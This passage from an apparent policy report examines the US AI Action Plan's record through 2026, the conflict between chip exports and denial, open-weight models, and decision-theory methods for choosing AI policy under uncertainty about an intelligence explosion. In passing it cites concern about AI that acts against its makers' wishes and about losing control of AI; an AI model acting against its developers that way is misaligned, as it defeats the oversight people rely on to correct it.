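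Ball was looking back after a year and was about to join OpenAI, so hindsight may have affected his account. Agencies also have to follow the plan as written, whatever he hoped they would later read into it.

The plan's gaps show what it takes from each view more clearly than its vocabulary does. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion would want to know which chips China may buy, but the plan doesn't specify them. Ball explained that it calls only for firm enforcement of whatever export controls exist, because the Commerce Department writes its own rules. The standards for high-security data centres apply to facilities that serve the military and intelligence agencies. For private labs, the plan recommends only that agencies work with developers to protect their AI from hackers and insiders. None of its 103 actions would have labs report how much of their research is done by AI.

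The adoption actions also have gaps. Ball wanted case studies of particular industries, such as what the health department could do about hospital record-keeping, and a trial of AI in the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs one of the world's largest public health systems. He ran out of time for both. The plan, which doesn't depend on either forecast, therefore combines an adoption programme that has little detail on individual industries with an enforcement programme that takes no position on what to deny to whom.

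The way Ball drafted the plan helps explain this. He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, and described the result as 20 to 40 parallel negotiations. He later thought the plan read like three dozen separate objectives without a common strategy. But the Commerce Department, which both promotes and restricts exports, saw nearly the whole plan, so the drafting process can't fully explain the conflict over exports.

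### What companies wanted and critics thought

The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before Ball finished the plan. Anthropic came closest to the explosion view in its March 2025 comments. It expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for tighter chip controls, better security at labs and government testing of models. But it also wanted faster adoption in government and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material and an export policy that would spread American AI. Google made similar requests on copyright and state laws, and wanted export controls that burdened American cloud companies less.

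In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra explains the reasoning for such a mixture. He distinguishes a race to the frontier, a race to spread AI around the world and a race to adopt it for security and the economy. Anthropic supports export controls to help the US in the first two, because it expects hardware to be America's advantage for several years.

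All three companies got much of what they wanted on energy and government adoption. The plan also directs agencies to consider states' AI laws when they award AI funding, which puts pressure on states with burdensome laws. Anthropic got better enforcement of chip controls but no commitment to tighten them. The plan takes no action on copyright.

The reception was warmer than Ball had expected. According to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, AI safety groups and the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, could both support it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* mainly objects that many provisions are too weak to achieve their goals. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* criticizes the plan for not addressing superintelligence, which could leave the country unprepared for machines that act against their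 makers' wishes.

Commentators closer to the diffusion view praised the plan for leaving out AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) calls the omission "a good thing", because AGI has no clear definition and distracts from questions about how people will use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the adoption measures but wants deeper reform. For example, if AI produced many more candidate drugs, small improvements to the approval process would not be enough. Approval reform matters under either view of AI, since a slow process holds up more drugs when research is faster.

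The plan's description of AI as a race drew the most fundamental criticism. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a leader's success helps its followers. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had one four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they attribute those leads to factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software.

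They also doubt that self-improving AI could create a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and think rivals would catch up once the rivals' systems also began improving themselves. This is the weakest part of their argument. Estimates of returns to research effort leave open whether progress would accelerate, and a lead of a few months might be enough for a cyber operation that a rival couldn't undo. Their case is stronger against the plan's economic claims. AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers tied to one social network, so having the largest ecosystem now may not secure the market in the long run.

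### Selling AI abroad while denying chips to rivals

The plan calls for selling complete packages of American AI, from chips and models to applications and technical standards, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. It also calls for keeping advanced chips from adversaries. These aims can conflict, because a buyer in an allied country can pass chips on to a rival or rent them over the internet to a customer in China.

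Supporters of exports expect them to bring in revenue that chipmakers can spend on their next designs. They also expect influence, because a country that has built its data centres and trained its engineers around American products would find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* describes the plan as an attempt to gain influence by coordinating export restrictions with allies and making other countries more dependent on American infrastructure. The plan warns that those countries will turn to America's rivals if the US refuses to sell.

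Ball told Statecraft that there is a legitimate case for selling some chips to China, provided the US tightens its controls on chipmaking equipment. He would have the government decide in advance how far exported chips may outperform the best Chinese chip and how many China may buy. That would limit the gain to Chinese labs and let companies plan ahead.

The revenue argument is weaker when chips are scarce. Ball expected that, for the next couple of years, Nvidia would sell every chip that its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, could make. In that case, each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for American buyers and adds little to Nvidia's income. Exports bring in more money once production catches up with demand, or if foreign customers pay higher prices.

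Critics reply that exports spread capability along with dependence. The deals are large enough for small leaks to matter. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, a $20 billion deal covers 500,000 chips. If 2% of them ended up serving Chinese developers, that would be 10,000 chips. If those chips were as powerful as the H200, their combined computing power would be about thirteen times the threshold at which the November 2026 rule on rented compute begins to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers.

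The products that create the most dependence also transfer the most capability. If Arbel and Tokson are right that users treat AI models as interchangeable, a foreign company can replace an American model quite easily, but replacing a data centre and all the software written for its chips is much harder. An American company could reduce the risk by running the data centre itself and refusing unsuitable customers, but the host country might then want a data centre of its own.

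Dependence gives Washington influence only if Washington could cut off supply, and buyers know this. Ball said that foreigners, especially Europeans, often told him they feared the Americans would get angry and turn off the models. He spent much of his time abroad assuring them otherwise. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which by Ball's account came with about 90 minutes' notice, gave every government considering an American package a reason to keep a second supplier.

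The export programme started slowly. Commerce received 78 applications but had announced no winners by late August 2026. In mid-November it chose 33 consortia, groups of companies that offer a package together. The consortia, whose members include the software company Salesforce, will get priority in export reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) that companies could apply for specific sales opportunities from 30 November.

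That month Commerce also agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The week it picked the consortia, the department also published new restrictions on foreign data centres, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Commerce is thus approving large deals with selected governments and demanding licences where it suspects smuggling. This can work if officials can tell the two kinds of customer apart and keep checking after the chips arrive.

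It is also unclear how much influence the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft and not just to approve deals companies would have made anyway. If a country would have bought the chips without the programme, Washington gains influence only by attaching conditions, such as security checks or limits on resale.

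### Promoting open-weight models while guarding a lead

The plan's support for open-weight models creates a similar conflict. The plan says these models let startups avoid depending on one vendor, and let companies and agencies use AI on data they can't send to an outside provider. It also says the models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in some industries and in research worldwide. For example, a hospital can adapt an American model on its own servers, which spreads American AI without the US government having to approve a sale.

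But rivals can download the same weights. Export controls make it harder for a Chinese lab to get the chips to train a model, but an open release gives it a trained model for free. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek built smaller versions of its reasoning model on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta in turn reportedly assigned teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. An open release can therefore help the country it comes from, but it can't be limited to friendly users.

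How much an open release harms the US depends on what rivals already have. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models, so an American open model six months behind would give Chinese labs little new capability, and it would give American companies an alternative to Chinese models. If an intelligence explosion were near, releasing the weights of a model that could do most AI research would do far more harm, because any country with enough chips could then use it to start one.

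The plan does not distinguish between these cases and leaves the decision to developers. It also does less for open-weight models than its language suggests. Only one of the five actions it lists for them directly promotes their use. Under that action, a Commerce Department agency would bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt the models. The other four concern research planning and access to computing for academics and startups.

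The industry remains divided over open models. The Wilson Center reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has repeatedly called them inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and other companies have formed an Open Secure AI Alliance to support them. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

Ball calls himself a "spiritual supporter" of open source but thinks its economics and security risks are "pretty rough" for language models. He is more optimistic about open models for robots, because a lawnmower company won't train an advanced robotics model of its own and he can't imagine such a model raising the same security concerns.

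### What the government had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center checked the public record on all 103 actions as of 27 August 2026. It judged seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33. An action counts as complete once an agency has produced what the plan called for, such as a report or a purchasing system, even if the result has had no effect. The audit has no separate category for abandoned actions.

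Ball had estimated in June that the plan was 30–40% done, counting classified work, and mentioned military adoption in particular. Some of the 33 unverified actions may therefore be under way in secret. Agencies are also unlikely to publicise their intelligence on foreign labs.

As part of the adoption measures, the Labor Department published a guide to AI literacy and announced about $50 million in retraining grants. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. The National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams. Agencies can also buy AI at a discount through the General Services Administration (GSA), but the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically recording what they learned from buying it.

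Infrastructure received more money but produced fewer results. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, 38 times the amount offered in retraining grants. Federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Data centre projects in Richmond and Ohio entered a programme for faster federal permits. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres or new power that it could attribute to the plan. That is unsurprising after 13 months, but such projects may finish too late to matter if the critical period falls in 2027 or 2028.

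On preserving the lead, CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, published evaluations of several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed the hacking ability of another, Kimi K3. The public record doesn't show whether other agencies use these findings. The Wilson Center also found that the administration had made no major changes to the chipmaking equipment controls it inherited, although the plan had called for new controls on components. The November rule later tightened access to chips.

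Some of the plan's actions had produced few or no public results. The plan called for a market where startups could buy computing by the hour or in advance, as traders buy commodities, but no federal effort had created one. Instead, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements for private financing of computing. The plan also called for enforceable rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The Wilson Center found neither those rules nor the proposed system for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

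Agencies departed most clearly from the plan in decisions they made outside it. The plan promotes American AI abroad, but the June order cut foreign users off from two American models. The plan also urges the military to adopt AI aggressively, but the Pentagon declared one of its main AI suppliers a supply-chain risk. And it gives CAISI the central role in testing frontier models, but a June 2026 executive order gave the National Security Agency a leading role in classified tests of their hacking abilities. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reports that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities has strayed from the plan and created uncertainty in the market.

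Ball thinks the administration first took the risks too lightly and then reacted in ways that didn't address them. He thinks career officials and junior political staff are carrying out the plan quite well, while cabinet secretaries, who may never have read it, respond to each crisis as it comes.

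## How to choose a policy without knowing which view is right

The AI Action Plan takes no position on whether an intelligence explosion is coming, so the officials who carry it out have to divide money and staff between the two aims without a forecast. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can show how confident someone would have to be in one view to prefer a policy, and how much they would lose if they were wrong, though it can't supply the forecast itself.

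*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the usual starting point. A decision maker lists the available policies and the possible futures, then scores each policy in each future. The decision maker drops any policy if another does at least as well in every future and better in some. Nearly all researchers agree on these steps. Usually no single policy is best in every future, so the decision maker still has to choose among the remaining policies, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

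### An example with invented scores

Suppose the US can put lead preservation first, put adoption first, or mix the two. The table gives invented scores for how well the country would do under each policy if an intelligence explosion came soon and if AI spread slowly instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score any policy gets in the same future.

| Policy | Score in an explosion | Score in slow diffusion | Regret in an explosion | Regret in slow diffusion | Maximum regret |
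|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Adoption first | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixture | 7 | 6.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

No policy here is worse than another in both futures, so all three stay on the list.

### Expected value and minimax regret

Expected value weights each score by the probability of that future. If p is the probability of an explosion, the policies are worth:

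- Lead first: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p
- Adoption first: 0p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p
- Mixture: 7p + 6.5(1 − p) = 6.5 + 0.5p

The mixture is the best of the three policies when the chance of an explosion is between about 18% and about 54%. Below that range adoption first is best, and above it lead first is best. A sceptic who puts the chance at 20% and a believer who puts it at 50% should therefore both support the mixture. Without the mixture they would disagree, because the other two policies break even at one third.

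The drawback of expected value is that it needs a probability, and there is little to base one on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a RAND review, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the median was 2060. Prediction markets point to the 2030s, and some lab leaders expect human-level AI within one to four years. Nobody has a track record of predicting when such AI will arrive, because it hasn't happened yet.

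Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which in the example is the mixture. It requires the scores and the list of futures but no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule in 1951 because he thought judging a policy only by its worst score was too pessimistic.

Choosing without probabilities ignores evidence about what is likely. If the chance of an explosion were only 5%, adoption first would have an expected value of 7.6 and the mixture about 6.5, but the mixture would still have the smallest maximum regret. An analyst can also change the result by adding a far-fetched future to the list without giving any reason to expect it. Dominitz and Manski warn that a list can be too long as well as too short, since a long list may ignore credible evidence and a short one may reflect unwarranted certainty.

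The two methods can work together. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses both on 100 versions of an economic climate model, built from published components. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each version, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across versions. This procedure carries over to AI policy, though the study's climate results would be a poor guide. Economists could put probabilities on the returns to research effort within a model of an intelligence explosion, and use regret for the dispute over whether such a model applies. In the climate study, the method favoured faster emissions cuts, so minimising regret doesn't always mean moving slowly.

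### Why a mixture can beat both pure policies

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains a rule that Manski published in 2009 for planners who can give one treatment to some people and another to the rest. To minimise maximum regret, the planner divides the maximum regret of giving everyone treatment A by the sum of that regret and the maximum regret of giving everyone treatment B. The result is the share of people who should get B.

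In the example, this rule gives adoption 5/(5 + 10), or a third, of the effort and lead preservation two thirds. If benefits rise in proportion to effort, this split scores about 6.7 in an explosion and 4.7 in slow diffusion, with a regret of 3.3 in both. The mixture in the table does better in both futures, particularly in slow diffusion, where it scores 6.5.

The table therefore assumes that the first part of the effort on each aim does the most good. Closing the busiest smuggling route, for instance, may take much less effort than closing the last one. If benefits rose in proportion to effort, the expected value of a split would be an average of the values of the two pure policies, so it could never exceed the higher one. Anyone who recommends a split on grounds of expected value has to show that returns diminish or that some measures serve both aims.

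### Robust decision making

Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to their separate work at RAND in the early 1990s on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move away from communism. Analysts using the method start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They run the policy through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails, then change it and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

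The method needs a model, a range for each uncertain assumption and a definition of acceptable performance. If a score of 5 is acceptable in the example, the mixture passes in both futures, while each of the other policies fails in one. An analyst would then vary the assumptions until the mixture failed too. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends doing this for AI policy with thousands of scenarios.

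Nobody has a tested model that connects chip controls or worker training to national power, so thousands of model runs would mostly show what follows from the analysts' own guesses. The runs could still reveal which guesses matter most and deserve more research.

### Committing in stages

A government can also start small and decide later whether to go on. To compare this with committing now, it needs to estimate what it will learn and when, what it will lose by waiting, and which steps it can reverse. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if the alternative is irreversible and new information may arrive. They called this value quasi-option value.

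Suppose the chance of an explosion is 40%, which gives the mixture an expected score of 6.7 if adopted now. If the US could wait until it knew which future was coming and then choose the best policy, without losing anything by waiting, its expected score would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, or 2.1 points higher. But a country that starts preserving its lead only once an explosion is under way is unlikely to score 10. If the late start brought its score in that future below 4.75, waiting would be worse than adopting the mixture now.

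*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for firms, which can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. In the model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, but a pilot beats waiting only if the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari, an investor, also points out that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the small start builds skills that carry over to the full system.

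According to earlier research he cites, a staged commitment is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to proceed, a limited loss if they stop, and a meaningful decision still to make. An agency has such an option if it tests a tool in ten offices and sets a date for deciding whether to buy it for the rest, but not if it runs ten pilots with no money to extend any of them.

Stopping is harder when the project is large and a rival is close behind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any US government project to build AGI keep the option to stop prioritizing speed if compelling evidence shows that it can't build AGI safely. To make that option practical, the project's leaders would need procedures for an emergency pause and plans for talks with adversaries.

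### Changes that defeat the mixture

A mixture may do worse than the table shows if Congress funds only part of it, so the next table lowers its score by the same number of points in both futures.

| Points lost in each future | When the mixture has the highest expected value | Policy with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p between 0.18 and 0.54 | Mixture (3) |
| 1 | p between 0.29 and 0.38 | Mixture (4) |
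| 1.5 | Never | Mixture (4.5) |
| 2.5 | Never | Lead first (5) |

If the loss exceeds about 1.3 points, the mixture no longer has the highest expected value at any probability. It still has the smallest maximum regret until the loss reaches 2 points, so the two methods give different answers for losses between about 1.3 and 2 points. In that range, an official would have to decide whether to trust a rough probability or use none.

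Adding a third possible future can also change which policy is best. Suppose an explosion comes late, and strict denial would by then have driven China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Suppose also that in this future lead first scores 2, adoption first scores 7, and a mixture with narrow, well-enforced controls scores 5.

Using the original table, an official who puts the chance of an explosion at 60% would choose lead first, which scores 7.2 to the mixture's 6.8. If a third of that 60% is the chance of a late explosion, lead first drops to 5.6 and the mixture is better at 6.4. The maximum regrets stay at 5, 10 and 3.

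The mixture does much worse if its controls leak, which Rhodium worries will happen if enforcement is half-hearted. If the leaky mixture scores only 1 in the late explosion, its maximum regret rises to 6, and lead first then has the smallest maximum regret. The two policies have the same expected value, 5.6. How well the government carries out a mixture can therefore matter as much as the forecast.

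### Timing, reversibility and effects on the future

Some preparations take so long that they have to begin before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. Chipmakers need years to add security features, and Congress needs years to build a system that could support workers through a sudden loss of jobs. If they wait for proof that these measures are needed, they may finish too late. Officials can wait for better evidence before adopting a rule that they can write and enforce in a month.

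A preference for reversible policies can favour either permission or restriction. The US can't take back a chip once it has been sold or a model once anyone can download its weights, which is a reason to delay the sale or release. But lifting an export control doesn't close the factories China built in response to it, or win back customers who have switched suppliers. A restriction that is legally temporary may have permanent effects, so officials should ask which effects would remain if they withdrew it.

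Policies can also change which future occurs. Sarma and colleagues note that even forecasts can have this effect, because predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing and became a target the industry planned around.

In the example, suppose putting the lead first sets off a race that raises the chance of an explosion from 40% to 60%. Lead first then has an expected score of 7.2, compared with 6.7 for the mixture, which leaves the chance at 40%. Lead first scores higher only because it makes its own best future more likely. Now suppose an explosion also brings a danger of losing control of AI, which lowers every policy's score in that future by six points. The expected scores fall to 3.6 for lead first and 4.3 for the mixture. The regrets don't change, because the gaps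 between the policies within each future are the same. Minimax regret in this form therefore doesn't count the harm a policy does by making a worse future more likely.

China will also react to what the US does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest as a game between the two countries. That approach requires estimating China's aims as well as America's, but unlike a table with scores for only one country, it can represent a race in which each side speeds up because the other does.

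### RAND's advice in 2026

Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat forecasts about AI as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would have severe consequences, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Language models wrote most of the text of their review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The review identifies investments that are worth making no matter when advanced AI arrives. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their capabilities and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on a forecast. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if progress will be rapid, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if there will be time to react.

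Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of government action to the kind of evidence that matters in each area.

| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before its release |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Continuously | Results take years, and stopping and restarting is costly |
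| Support for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure the effects, but must build the support systems beforehand |

They suggest signs that should make officials reconsider plans based on slow progress, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic has a similar but not identical measure, which tracks how much research its AI completes under light supervision. That measure rose so fast in 2026 that officials may need to reconsider those plans soon.

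Sarma and colleagues don't want such a sign to trigger a fixed response automatically. AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. A good threshold is hard to set in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. These are fair reasons to avoid automatic rules, but a review that nobody has to act on is easy to ignore. Officials could at least name in advance who must conduct the review and by what date.

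The advice has two limits. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations would come too late if human-level AI arrived before 2030, so they want officials to start immediately with those they can finish quickly. Continuous support for AI research also isn't neutral between the two views, since it may hasten an intelligence explosion.

Other discussions use the phrase "no-regrets" for actions that help in many futures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress and outside experts discussed such actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In decision theory, an action has no regret only if it is the best available in every future, which is rare. Most actions called "no-regrets" are useful in every future but take money from something that might have been more useful.

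In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a March 2026 RAND paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues name two conditions that any AI strategy must protect for people to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough to make that possible. In the example, a policy should be unacceptable if it risks a future in which people can no longer correct their mistakes, however high it scores elsewhere.

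In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a note from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yuan (2026) highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing the ability to determine their own course. This shared aim gives them a reason to cooperate even if they disagree about how soon advanced AI will come, but it doesn't give either a way to check that the other is cooperating.

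*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) responds to similar concerns by proposing to make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win a race or slow AI down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience, arguing that a country that reaches advanced AI second could still gain more from it over time if it suffered fewer costly accidents. That would reduce the regret of losing the race, unless the winner had already used its lead to do something irreversible.

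### Whether hedging is an excuse

A mixed policy is politically convenient because it gives every agency something to announce. A government can fund half of an enforcement programme and half of a training programme, then say it has prepared for both futures. The Action Plan's record gives some reason to worry about this, since agencies had only partly completed about half of its actions after a year. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises Washington to "balance near- and long-term AI bets", but officials could say that almost any budget does that.

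The best answer to critics of a mixed policy is to make it specific enough that officials can tell if it is failing. Each part needs a minimum budget. If the government can't fund a part at that level, it should drop it and give the money to another part rather than run everything badly. Each part also needs a measurable result and a date for deciding whether to continue. Preserving the lead and speeding adoption compete more for some resources than for others. The officials who review chip licences don't negotiate software contracts for other agencies, but both programmes need scarce technical experts and White House attention.

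Hedging is also the wrong choice for someone with good reasons to be confident in one of the views. On the original scores, a person who puts the chance of an explosion at 80% should prefer lead first, which has an expected score of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for the mixture. At 10%, they should prefer adoption first, which scores 7.2, compared with about 6.6 for the mixture. An official who recommends a mixture should therefore be able to say what evidence would lead them to abandon it.

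## Policies that hold up under both views, and policies that do not

An official without a settled forecast can begin with measures that both camps already support. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists such measures in its second half. It is by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

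### The joint statement

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended in July 2025, organised by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised not to find more. Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

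Their agreement included a forecast. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper, and they all expect AI to remain a normal technology until it arrives. In late 2025 they all thought it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely thought so. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Until then, they expected partly automated research to speed up AI progress, but not dramatically. METR's finding a year later that progress at Anthropic had doubled casts doubt on that forecast, so officials shouldn't rely on policies that make sense only if it is right.

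The joint statement recommends requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and having independent auditors evaluate AI systems during and after training. It also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers, a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who test models, and more government expertise in tracking AI and evaluating models. It describes the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, but does not recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". It opposes letting today's AI run critical systems by itself, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making. It also calls on governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen, but they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

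The statement contains no position on export controls and omits chips, open-weight models and the security of model weights, so it gives no guidance to an official deciding on a chip licence.

### Agreement on actions without agreement on reasons

Legal scholars call this kind of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement. The parties agree on what to do, but not necessarily on why. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without settling where rights come from. Such agreements are useful when the parties need to act before they can settle the underlying argument.

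Protection for AI whistleblowers holds up under both views because the same law can cover employees who report different kinds of problems. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion wants an engineer to be able to warn the government that a lab has automated its research. Someone who holds the diffusion view may care more about protecting an employee who knows that a company has hidden the harm its product does.

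The two sides agree for different reasons, and their agreement can break down when those reasons call for different actions. Suppose an auditor finds that an unreleased model can do nearly all of a lab's research. Kokotajlo might want the lab to stop, while Narayanan might want it to publish the finding and carry on. The joint statement calls for audits but does not specify what should follow a bad result. Such vagueness makes a statement easier to sign but harder to turn into law, so it helps to test specific versions of each policy. Below, a policy counts as robust if it does acceptably well whichever view is right, and as a bet if it does well under one view and badly under the other.

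### Reporting and independent audits

The explosion view gives the more urgent reason for mandatory reporting, since a lab could automate its research without any outsider noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor want reporting because much is unknown about AI in use. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that there is little research on how attackers use AI in practice, and they treat gathering evidence as a policy goal in itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends starting with rules that require companies to publish information about their systems, based on clear standards.

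The two groups therefore want different data. To detect an intelligence explosion, officials need figures on how far AI research is automated, while managing slow diffusion requires reports of accidents, misuse and ordinary use. A company could supply both in one report. Its staff would have wasted some time on the automation questions if no explosion came. The other questions would still help officials catch misuse even if one did.

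Secrecy is a harder problem. The joint statement calls for news of the latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results to reach the public quickly, whereas anyone trying to preserve a lead wants rivals to learn as little as possible. Much of this conflict disappears if companies publish what a model can do and tell only auditors how they built it, but news that an approach works can still help a competitor. A company could report such results to the government at once and to the public some months later. With that arrangement, and a threshold that exempts small developers, reporting and audits hold up under both views.

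### Government capacity to evaluate models

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues at CSET, 2025) compares five rival American plans for governing AI to find assumptions they share. The plans came from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, academics, California legislators and members of Congress. Most depend on skilled people and established procedures for managing AI, but they disagree about which techniques reduce risk best. The paper advises governments to invest in whatever many plans need, because that keeps later choices open. The Centre for Future Generations reaches a similar conclusion for Europe, where it wants deeper technical expertise throughout government and faster ways to revise policy.

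In an intelligence explosion, expert staff could recognise when a lab was close to fully automating its research. If AI spreads slowly, the same staff could test a benefits tool before an agency bought it, or help regulators write rules that companies can follow. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, which had an unclear legal status until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones, certified pilots and commercial uses then grew rapidly.

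At an illustrative $300,000 each, a team of 200 specialists would cost only $60 million a year, slightly more than the Labor Department's retraining grants under the AI Action Plan. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, because the labs want the same people and many recruits will come from companies they later have to judge. Even so, this is one of the easiest policies to defend under both views.

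### Security of model weights

Under the explosion view, theft of model weights could erase the American lead. Narayanan and Kapoor see such theft as one of several shocks a country should be able to withstand, along with the release of a powerful open-weight model. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, stealing weights saves a thief only months. Even under the diffusion view, companies have trade secrets to protect, and countries have reason to keep the best hacking tools from criminals for as long as they can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the second reason in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for states to protect weights from terrorists and small hostile states.

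How much security is justified depends on the forecast, but measures against criminals and disgruntled employees make sense under both views. RAND's highest security level calls for a completely isolated network, which would keep a commercial model away from its customers and slow the people who work on it. If no intelligence explosion came, a company would have given up revenue to avoid losing a few months' lead. Some of the preparations for isolation are too slow to leave until they are needed, so the government should help pay for those now. It should ask labs to isolate their models only when the labs' own reports show research approaching full automation.

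### Cyber and biological defences

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few actors. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that nuclear nonproliferation could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They see no equivalent in AI, whose core techniques are widely known. A country that relies on restricted access will be unprepared when training gets cheaper or somebody leaks a model.

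Restricted access can also weaken a country directly. If most organisations depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Much of the safety research also requires close study of the best models, which only the few companies that have them could do.

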